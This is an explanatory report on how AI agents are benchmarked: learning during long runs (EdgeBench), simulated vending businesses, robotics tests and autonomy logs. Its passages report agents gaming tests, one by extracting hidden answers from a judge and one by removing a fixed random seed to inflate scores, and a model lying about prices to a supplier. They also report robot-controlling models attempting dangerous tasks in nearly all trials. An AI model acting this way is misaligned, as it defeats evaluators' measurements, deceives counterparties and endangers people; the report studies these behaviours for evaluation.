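In the search tasks, later searches depend on earlier ones less than the design suggests. With a keyword-search memory, GPT-5-mini got the final search right in 28% of tasks but, on average, only 9% of the searches in a task. If the final answer depended on every earlier one, that average would be at least 28%. Agents can evidently find some final answers without solving the earlier steps, so success on these tasks is weaker evidence of memory than success at planning a trip would be.

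### EdgeBench: learning during a long run

ByteDance's Seed group published *EdgeBench* in July 2026 to measure whether agents improve while they work. Its 134 tasks cover science and machine learning (39), software (36), optimisation (19), professional work (19), formal mathematics (13) and games (8). Agents have at least 12 hours for each task. Human experts' recorded effort averages 57.2 hours per task, with a maximum of 320. ByteDance left out tasks that depend mainly on vision because it would be hard to distinguish poor learning from poor visual perception.

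An agent gets feedback in two ways. It can run its own tests in its workspace without limit, for instance to see whether a program crashes or a proof checker accepts a step. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score, a verdict or comments. This feedback is scarcer because submissions are limited and the agent must wait between them. The test software also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result, so researchers can see improvement between submissions.

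ByteDance ran each of five models three times on each task and recorded the best score so far at every point. These are the scores averaged over all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
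| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

The researchers fitted each average with what they call a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is run time, S_max is the score the curve levels off at, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half of that score, and β is the steepness. It is the same S-shape that METR fits to success rates, but it rises with the agent's run time instead of falling with the human time of the task. With a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 48 minutes and β = 1, the formula gives 39.3, 45.8, 50.0 and 51.6 for the times in the table, all within 0.3 points of Opus 4.8's scores. (These are round numbers chosen to show how the formula works, not ByteDance's fitted values.)

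### How strong the evidence for a scaling law is

ByteDance calls this relation a scaling law, by analogy with the regular way models improve as they train on more data. Its main evidence is that the curve fits closely, with an average R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. The same type of curve fits each of the six task groups, as well as both the 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and the 72-hour runs on 18 tasks.

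A close fit was likely because a best-so-far score can never go down. Averaging some 400 such records per model produces a smooth line that climbs quickly and then flattens, which many formulas can match. ByteDance tried three other S-shaped curves, and their typical errors were 0.398, 0.402 and 0.404 points, against 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. These differences of about a hundredth of a point are too small to single out one formula. The data do rule out steady improvement with the logarithm of time, which had an error of 0.717.

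Prediction is a better test. Fitted to only the first 6.5 hours, the curve predicted scores for the remaining hours to within one point on average for all five models. But the models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth, so a forecast of no further gains would also have been fairly close.

ByteDance also offers a theory of why the curve has this shape. It treats a task as many small pieces of score, where solving one piece makes related ones easier to solve. If x is the share of the attainable score the agent has reached, the theory gives

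dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little remains to be done. The logarithm comes from a further assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching the agent has to do. The theory shows how such a curve could arise, but ByteDance did not observe these links between pieces in its tasks. ByteDance expects the law to fail where a task has a strong bottleneck, or where agents' speed of progress varies too much between tasks.

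The law also applies only to averages. On single tasks, scores stay flat for hours, jump and stall again. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 224 attempts, but only 27 of them raised its best score by 0.1 percentage points or more. The EdgeBench curves therefore support a regular pattern of diminishing returns over a large mix of tasks, for runs of up to about three days, but they can't be used to predict how much an agent will improve at a particular task overnight.

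### Learning or lucky attempts

As with groups of agents, a rising best score can come from extra attempts rather than learning, so ByteDance ran a control with Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. The agent either worked continuously for 12 hours, keeping its files and feedback, or made six separate two-hour attempts from scratch, of which only the best counted. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1. Accumulated experience therefore added 6.9 points, but the restarts achieved most of the continuous run's score without it.

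Newer models also seem to improve faster during a run. On 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same, the gain over the first two hours was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. On ByteDance's trend line through the leading models, this gain doubles about every three months. However, a newer model with the same first score may know more about the subject from training and need only a little feedback to apply it, which would look like faster learning. The doubling time is for points gained in two hours, so it is not comparable with METR's doubling time for the length of tasks.

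An agent that receives feedback can learn to exploit a test without learning the skill it is meant to measure. While ByteDance was developing a task about predicting fluid flow, an agent made more than 400 submissions and worked out the hidden answers from the errors the judge returned. Its table of answers scored a perfect 1.000, whereas the best attempt that modelled the physics scored 0.165. In a game, another agent removed a fixed random seed so that its results would vary more, and got a best score of 1,501 with an average of 484. ByteDance revised or dropped the affected tasks before the main experiment and limited what the judge reveals, but does not claim to have prevented every such exploit.

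### Vending-Bench: a year in business

Agents in EdgeBench can improve the same piece of work repeatedly, but in a business, a bad order uses up money and leaves stock in the storeroom. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in commercial settings, built Vending-Bench to measure whether an agent stays coherent under these conditions while running a single simulated vending machine.

In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet collapsed after about 18 simulated days. The model treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, and its attempts to restock the machine failed. It searched for a support team that did not exist, then announced that the business was closing. When the daily fees continued, it wrote emails protesting about unauthorised charges. The trouble started with the mistake about deliveries, on which the model based everything it did next.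 This happened too early in the run to be the result of forgetting over many months.

The successor, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a simulated year. The agent starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent has tools for notes and reminders. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

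Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the September standings. The most recent figures are from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, which reported in mid-November that Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead and that Claude Fable 5.2 was twelfth. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Final balance | Reported |
|---|---|---|
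| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | September 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | September 2026 |

Small gaps between models mean little. Opus 5 was only $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 in September, and Andon gives Opus 5's balance a margin of $2,094 either way. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description of the benchmark by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The best model earned about a quarter of that, although the estimate does not come from a person actually playing.

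Most of the failures Andon describes in the newer test are expensive mistakes, not collapses. GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before agreeing on the order, but the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda at $2.40 each, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports. Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and recalled details from the paper about it. It treated bankruptcies and complaints as part of the test, ordered too little to get wholesale prices and paid 40% more than necessary for its goods. The model also had memory lapses, and Andon attributes only part of its low score to its caution, 新智元 reports.

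The best agents keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and find good prices, so the balance depends on bargaining as well as memory. Dishonesty can also raise the balance. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. Models recall prices incorrectly so often that Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the price up.

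Profits in a simulation may not carry over to real trade. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models start real businesses. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. These losses don't refute the simulated results, because finding customers for a new website is a different job from filling a machine that people already walk past, but they show that the simulation leaves out much of running a business.

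### Separating memory from other abilities

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, measures separate parts of the operation because it is hard to tell from final outcomes why agents succeed or fail. To find out whether memory is the cause, an evaluator needs to compare runs that differ only in memory.

In the shop, the evaluator could wipe the agent's notes every night, let it keep its own, or give it a perfect handover note each morning. Suppose the agent succeeds in 20% of weeks without notes, 35% with its own and 80% with perfect ones. Perfect notes then add 60 percentage points while its own add only 15, so better notes are the obvious thing to work on. If perfect notes raised its success only to 40%, the main problem would be something else, such as planning or arithmetic.

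EdgeBench's restarts erase the agent's half-finished program as well as its knowledge of what did not work, so the 6.9-point gain reflects the value of everything the agent had accumulated, not memory alone. If each restart kept the latest version of the work but not the notes and feedback, the test would show how much of the gain came from memory.

MemoryArena comes closest to testing perfect recall when it shows the agent its whole history word for word. In mathematics, this history averages about 18,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which fits easily into a modern context window. GPT-5-mini still solved only 21% of those tasks, and it completed none of the trip-planning tasks, where histories were about 41,000 tokens long. The model had the full history, so it must have failed to pick out what mattered or to reason correctly with it. The test is an imperfect control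 because the history also contains the agent's earlier mistakes, whereas a perfect memory would supply the right answers to the earlier steps.

He and colleagues also tested GPT-5-mini with nine other memory systems. Its average success rate ranged from 12% to 20%, compared with 16% for the full history. The highest score came from a simple search for passages with a similar meaning. The five systems that manage their own store of condensed or reorganised memories scored 12% to 14%. Most of these differences are small, especially as the average gives the 20 physics tasks the same weight as the 270 trips, so solving one more physics task raises it by a full percentage point. The difference was larger for the web searches, whose records run to more than 120,000 tokens. Keyword search raised success on them from 6% with the full history to 28%.

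Changing the model while keeping the full history gives the opposite pattern. In shopping, the share of correct purchases rose from 43% with GPT-4.1-mini to 79% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in the web searches all four models stayed between 2% and 7%. None of the nine memory systems raised GPT-5-mini's shopping score above the 58% it reached with its full history. A better model helps most when the facts are already in front of it, and a better memory system when the record is too long for the model to use directly.

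A weak model can also hide the differences between memory systems. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested several systems on MemoryArena's trips with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, and all of them met between 2.6% and 4.0% of the conditions. Qwen3-8B met 3.8% with MemoryArena's own keyword search, whereas GPT-5-mini had met 45% with the same search.

The size of the context window can affect a ranking. ByteDance ran Opus 4.8 on 42 EdgeBench tasks with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. Although the agent could save files in both cases, it scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. In the main comparison, Opus 4.8 mostly used the larger window and beat GPT-5.5, which had a 256,000-token window, by 2.9 points. GPT-5.5 might have come first if the windows had been similar in size.

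## Simulated and physical trials: what an agent can do with a body

The agents in the memory tests worked with files, messages and software. A body adds several difficulties. When a shop's agent orders twelve cartons of milk, the ordering system receives exactly that number. But a robot reaching for one of the cartons has only an estimate of its position from cameras, and knocks it over if its arm stops two centimetres too far to the left.

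The world also keeps moving while the robot works out what to do. In one laboratory task in *Roboclock* (2026), a benchmark of how well robots keep to time limits, the robot has to catch a tube as it tips over. The human reference time is 1.69 seconds, and the robot has 6.76 seconds in the easy version and 2.12 in the hard one. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, GPT-6 Astra is unusually good at controlling robots for a language model, but it pauses for seconds between movements. Those pauses would probably make it miss the tube in the hard version.

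An agent can restore a deleted file from a backup, but many physical mistakes, such as dropping a jar, are permanent. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheeled robot that drove towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning and went over the edge. A robot can also hurt people, so evaluators need to know which instructions it will refuse. The company Robocurve asked Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra to perform four dangerous tasks with robot arms, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. The models attempted the task in 158 of 160 trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

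### Planning and movement

Many robots divide the work between two AI models. A language model plans the steps, such as moving the older yoghurts to the front before unpacking the new ones. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, then turns camera images and a short instruction into movements of the joints and grippers. In robotics, a policy is a program that turns what a robot senses into actions.

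Benchmarks often test only planning or only movement. *EAI Report* describes the Embodied Agent Interface Challenge of 2025, which tested language models on planning alone, with exercises such as interpreting a goal and putting actions in order. A model could do well on these without being able to pick up an object. Tests of VLAs often check whether a robot arm carries out a short instruction, which requires little planning.

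Some language models now do both jobs. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) let several models control a range of robot bodies, using direct motor commands in some tests and more general instructions in others. As with other agents, the harness can make a large difference. In another Robocurve experiment, which Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, GPT-6 Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and in 10 of 10 once it had new tools that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of running the model fell from $164 to $13 per attempt.

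### Scoring housework in a simulator

*BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) is a collection of 1,000 household activities in OmniGibson, a simulator that models solid objects, soft objects and liquids. The yearly BEHAVIOR Challenge used 100 activities in 2026, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The simulated robot has a wheeled base, a bending torso, two arms with grippers, and cameras on its head and wrists. Teams could train their policies on 200 recordings per activity of people operating the robot by remote control.

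The goal of each task is a list of conditions the simulator can check. For example, a task to put four bottles in the fridge and close the door has five conditions. A run counts as a full success only if the robot meets all five. The Q-score, which decides the ranking, gives partial credit for the share of conditions met, so a robot that puts three bottles in the fridge and leaves the door open scores 0.6. If a goal can be reached in more than one way, the score uses the version the robot came closest to completing, as the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains.

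Speed matters only through a time limit of 1.5 times the average human time for the task. The Q-score also has no separate penalty for damage, so a robot that breaks a jar on its way to the fridge loses no points unless the jar is part of the goal. A physical contest held in a Beijing apartment in August 2026 was stricter. Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, reports that robots lost points for collisions and dropped items, and that any human intervention halved the weight of the whole run.

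The simulation also pauses while the policy computes its next action. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) allows one second of processing per simulation step, with 30 steps per simulated second, so a policy can run about 30 times slower than real time. A single decision may take up to ten minutes.

### Results of the 2026 challenge

The organisers ran the leading entries on 20 hidden versions of each task. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results of the top six. The paper is by team IF1001, which came second.

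| Team | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| Anyverse | 0.498 | 32.0% |
| Autolab | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| XYRobot | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The winner completed nearly half of its runs. Its Q-score implies that it met an average of about 39% of the conditions in the runs it failed. Its lead over second place is clear, but the 1.6-point gap in full success rate between second and third could easily be chance.

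Progress since 2025 has been fast. That year's winner completed 12.4% of its runs on 50 tasks. IF1001 completed 38.1% on the same tasks in its own tests, with a time limit a quarter shorter. The 2025 winners raised their policy's Q-score on those tasks from 0.260 to 0.371 but finished ninth in 2026.

Results that teams report themselves need careful reading. IF1001 measured 40.9% full success on the public versions of all 100 tasks, close to its official result. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 45.4% on the public versions for a method called A²-MEAS, but Anyverse's entry, which has the same method name, completed 32.0% of the hidden versions. Choosing the best of several runs, which the rules forbid, inflates results even more. When IF1001 took its best past result for each version of each task, its success rate was 79.5%. A policy with a 41% chance of success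 on each attempt would reach about the same figure by counting the best of three independent attempts.

### Language models at the controls

The 2025 winners let GPT-6 Astra control the robot in 14 tasks where their own policy did badly (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*). Astra first practised on training versions of each task, where it could save the scene before a difficult step, try the step, check which conditions it had met and start again. The team then froze Astra's conversation and notes and started each test from a fresh copy. During the test, Astra wrote short programs that measured positions in the camera images and set one goal at a time, such as a position for the gripper. A separate controller turned each goal into joint movements.

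Astra's average Q-score on the 14 tasks was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the trained policy. The team made these measurements itself and chose the tasks partly because Astra had done better on them in trials. An episode took a median of 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars.

A test on all 100 tasks gives a better idea of Astra's general level. He, Ye and colleagues cite another team's system that used Astra and completed 37% of the tasks within the official limit on simulation steps, with one attempt per task. The 95% interval is roughly 28% to 47%, so the system may have been about as good as the leading trained policies or clearly worse than the winner.

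*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tests nine language models on controlling a simulated humanoid. Each model practises a task five times, keeps its notes and code, then attempts the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with a score of 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit, and fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 57.5.

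The results varied between tasks. In every navigation episode, every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra played the right melody on a toy piano every time. But the nine models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with a single piece of laundry in the washing machine. Laurente-Ticong reports that grasping was a persistent problem. Whenever a robot moved a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. In a separate test with a dish the models knew to be fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

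### LIBERO-Plus: the same task from another angle

Policies often train on the tasks they are tested on, so a high score may depend on the scene looking familiar. The best policies are close to perfect on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. π0.5, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, succeeds about 97% of the time.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) keeps these tasks but changes the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the instruction's wording, the lighting, the background, the object layout or the image noise. OpenVLA-OFT, another policy that does very well on the original tasks, averaged 69.6% after these changes. The older OpenVLA fell to 15.6%, and to 0.8% when only the camera moved.

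The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of OpenVLA-OFT and two newer models: MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (May 2026), and the model in *ΔWAM* (October 2026).

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | MCF-Proto | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 56.4 | 69.7 | 60.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 31.9 | 66.0 | 96.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5 | 80.1 | 91.2 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 98.3 | 86.8 |
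| Background | 93.3 | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| Object layout | 74.2 | 82.1 | 58.4 |

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. ΔWAM scores 87.8% overall and almost always succeeds from unfamiliar starting poses, but it fails about two times in five when the camera or the objects move. The best competing model in the same comparison reached 75.8% with a moved camera, still about 20 points below a typical top score on the original tasks. Some new designs do even worse. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) drops from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves, although it handles noisy images better than any other model in its comparison.

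The camera results may even overstate how well policies handle a new viewpoint. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera that overlooks the scene but not the one on the robot's wrist, so a policy can rely on the wrist camera's familiar view. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist view for this reason.

The effect of rewording an instruction also depends on how much the policy needs the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.0% of the time on reworded tasks in LIBERO's "Object" group, but only 53.2% in the "Goal" group. In the "Goal" group, the same scene can call for different actions, so the policy has to interpret the instruction. In the "Object" group, it can probably infer much of the task from the objects in the scene.

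### From the simulator to the stockroom

Success in a simulator does not guarantee success with a physical robot, and the BEHAVIOR entries show some of the reasons. When Astra estimated positions from ordinary images, its grasps missed by centimetres. Larchenko and colleagues switched to the simulator's depth images, which give the distance to every point, and the largest error in 3,598 measurements was about a thousandth of a millimetre. Physical depth cameras are often wrong by millimetres, and by more with glass or shiny packaging. Conditions in a real stockroom can also change while a model computes its next action.

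Physical machines fail in ways that simulators often leave out. In Robocurve's safety tests, 25 of 300 trials ended because an arm overheated. Excluding those trials raises Astra's completion rate from 61.9% to 64.5%, Tom's Hardware reports.

To measure the gap between simulated and physical performance, an evaluator would have to run the same policy on matching tasks in both settings. The BEHAVIOR results come only from the simulator, so they can't provide this comparison. Artificial Analysis has also run physical tests, but with robot arms instead of a humanoid, so the difference between its simulated and physical scores would also reflect the changes in body and tasks.

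### RoboArena: blind comparisons across laboratories

Physical trials avoid these doubts, but samples are small because each trial takes real time and someone has to put everything back afterwards. A robot that succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

Ranking closely matched agents can take more trials than most laboratories could run physically. In the RoboEval Challenge, a simulated contest, the top three entries were within 0.002 points of one another on 50 starting situations per task. The organisers then ran all three on 1,000 new situations per task. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) reports final scores of 0.988, 0.982 and 0.978, with every difference statistically significant.

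*RoboArena* (2025) spreads the work over many laboratories. Evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, run two policies without knowing which is which, and record which one did better. Because both policies face the same task in the same place, a laboratory's bad lighting or worn gripper affects both. The evaluators' preferences then produce a ranking. A common method for this gives each policy a strength s and assumes that

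P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's formula. The method finds the strengths that best fit all the results, so it can rank two policies that have never met, provided both have faced some of the same opponents.

The first RoboArena study made more than 600 comparisons between seven policies. If these were spread evenly over the 21 possible pairs, each pair would have about 29 comparisons, and a 19 to 10 result would still be compatible with the two policies being equally good. Results against shared opponents help, but the order of closely ranked policies remains uncertain.

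A network of volunteers also creates new ways to distort a ranking. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes teams that volunteered to judge policies but often did not finish their assigned evaluations. If evaluators drop some comparisons more readily than others, the remaining results are not a fair sample. RoboArena now marks policies with few results. Some of its developers also compete on it, including Nvidia, which built the benchmark with Stanford, Berkeley and others. Nvidia's DreamZero model ranked third in June 2026, according to The Star's *A Chinese robotics start-up beat Nvidia on a global AI ranking* (2026). Blind judging offers some protection against favouritism.

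Rankings from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. A policy may do well with one company's robot arm and badly with another's because the cameras, grippers or controllers differ.

### Butter-Bench: planning without hands

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, designed Butter-Bench to test a language model's planning in a real building separately from motor control. The robot is a small wheeled platform without arms. The model can take photographs, read a map, drive, turn and send messages, and its task is to deliver butter to someone.

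Sharrock and colleagues divided the job into five tasks and added a sixth that covers the whole delivery. The robot must find packages, work out from a "keep refrigerated" label which one contains butter, and notice that the customer has left the place marked on the map. It must also wait until the customer confirms taking the butter, and plan a long route in moves of no more than four metres. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web interface with the same tools, without knowing the layout in advance.

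People averaged 95%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. When the customer had moved, no model ever noticed and asked where they were. Six seconds after announcing in one run that the butter had arrived, Grok 4 was back at its charging dock.

The ranking of the models means little, because each made only 30 attempts and Gemini succeeded only once more than Claude. Some of the successes were also doubtful. Claude completed the long route in three of five attempts, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck, because the robot had drifted around a corner after repeated failures. But the gap between people and models is too large for such accidents to explain.

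These results date from October 2025, and all six models have since had successors. The perfect navigation scores in Artificial Analysis' test suggest that the best models no longer have serious trouble steering a robot to a known place. That test doesn't include a customer who wanders off or takes a minute to collect the butter, so it is poor evidence about whether newer models still make the social mistakes seen in Butter-Bench.

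### A time horizon for robots

Robotics has no established counterpart to METR's chart. Fithian calls robotics a great opportunity for time horizons, but warns that human time may not be the best measure of how hard a physical task is.

The BEHAVIOR results suggest a 50% horizon of roughly six minutes, since the tasks take people just under six minutes on average and the winner completed 48% of its runs. This figure is not comparable with METR's. The human times come from people operating a robot by remote control, and most of them would be faster with their own hands. The teams had 200 demonstrations of every task, whereas METR keeps its test tasks separate from those it uses to prepare an agent. The simulation pauses while the policy computes. The tasks also cover a narrow range of lengths, since the contest's time limits imply that even the longest takes people only about 15 minutes.

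It is also unclear whether longer physical tasks are reliably harder for robots. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some simple spatial tasks are quick for people but hard for AI. In Artificial Analysis' test, all nine models failed to load a few clothes into a washing machine, which takes a person less than a minute, but several could work out a sum and set the answer on an abacus. If the time a task takes people is a poor predictor of AI success, a fitted curve will still produce a horizon, but that horizon will be of little use for predicting success on the next task.

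A fair comparison with software agents would need physical tasks that last from seconds to hours, have steps that depend on one another, and are ones the robot has not practised. People would do each task by hand, to measure the human time that matters to an employer, and again through the robot's controls, to measure how much the robot's body slows the work. The robot would have to work in real time, and it would fail a task if it broke a jar or needed a technician to rescue it.

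Such a test would be slow. Thirty one-hour tasks, attempted six times each, would take a person 180 hours. Epoch AI estimates that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, so testing one policy would take 540 to 1,800 hours of robot time, plus the work of resetting the room 180 times.

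## Records of real use: how far agents work without people

In the tests described so far, evaluators chose the tasks and then mostly left the agent alone. In real use, people choose the tasks, answer the agent's questions, correct its mistakes and sometimes take over. Companies that develop agents log these interactions, and the logs are the best evidence of how much agents do without people.

### Grading autonomy

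*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role it leaves to its user. Similar scales existed before AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) describes Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines by remote control and the car industry's scale for self-driving.

| Level | User's role | Who does what | In the shop |
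|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action | The owner tells the agent to order twelve cartons of milk |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can edit the work or take over at any time | Owner and agent put the week's order together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's expertise and preferences | The agent plans the order and asks which crisps the customers like |
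| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it fails, faces a risk or needs approval | The agent asks only about orders above £200 |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read the logs or switch it off | The owner looks through last week's orders |

Feng and colleagues place Devin, a programming agent, at level 4 and The AI Scientist, which carries out research projects, at level 5. They think level 4 leaves open the question of how to stop users from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals. A user who clicks "approve" without reading is logged as an approver but is in practice an observer.

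Anthropic uses a scale by Epoch AI that grades pieces of work rather than agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels. At AL0, AI plays no part. At AL3, it does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use with nobody involved.

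### Why a grade is not a capability score

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes grading an agent's autonomy from its orchestration code, the software that runs the agent, without having the agent perform a task. Such a grade could show that an agent can spend money without asking permission, but not whether it buys the right things.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve every action. Turning on automatic approval gives it far more autonomy but doesn't make it better at programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore treats autonomy as a property of a deployment, which depends on the model, the user and the product's design.

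An agent's autonomy is evidence of its ability only in combination with results. If the shop's owner lets the agent order everything for a year and the shop does well, the agent can evidently do the job, but if the owner approves every order, the shop's success may be due to either of them.

### Four measures from a log

The simplest measure is how long an agent works before it stops or someone interrupts it. It depends on run time, so a faster model scores lower for the same work. Evaluators can also count interventions per task, but a low count may mean that the agent needed no help or that nobody was watching. The share of actions or sessions with automatic approval may reflect how much the user trusts the agent, or only that the user never changed the default setting.

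The share of tasks an agent finishes unaided comes closest to what an employer wants to know, but it is also the hardest to measure, because someone has to judge whether each task succeeded. The figure also depends on whether the denominator is all jobs or only successful ones, and a company that wanted to impress its customers would choose the second. Suppose the shop's agent gets 20 jobs in a week. It completes 11 alone and three with the owner's help, and fails at six. Its unaided share can be correctly reported as either 55% of all jobs or 79% of successful jobs.

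### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, uses two sets of records. Claude Code logs show whole sessions, but nearly all of those sessions concern software. Records from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' programs use Claude, cover thousands of customers but show only single actions, such as running a command or sending an email.

Anthropic measured the length of each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is cut off by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month.

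The rise was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product probably contributed. This is plausible, but the rise could also be smooth because users take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

Experienced users approve Claude's actions automatically more often, but they also interrupt it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, whereas experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users therefore appear to give the agent more autonomy if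 only approvals are measured, and less if only interruptions are.

Some of the difference may come from who becomes an experienced user. The approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged at least about five a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it more from the start.

An interruption also doesn't always mean the agent has failed. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, but 7% came from users who had received enough help to continue alone. Claude also stops on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. An agent that stops to ask which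 of two suppliers the owner prefers looks less autonomous, when measured by run time, than one that guesses.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, these results are better evidence of progress than the drop in interventions alone, because watching less closely would not be expected to improve results. But Claude judged which tasks were hard and whether they had succeeded.

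In the broader API records, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the records and sometimes labeled actions as involving a human when none was involved. The sample also consists of actions rather than jobs, so a programming agent that edits files 500 times counts a hundred times as much as one that sends five emails. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering.

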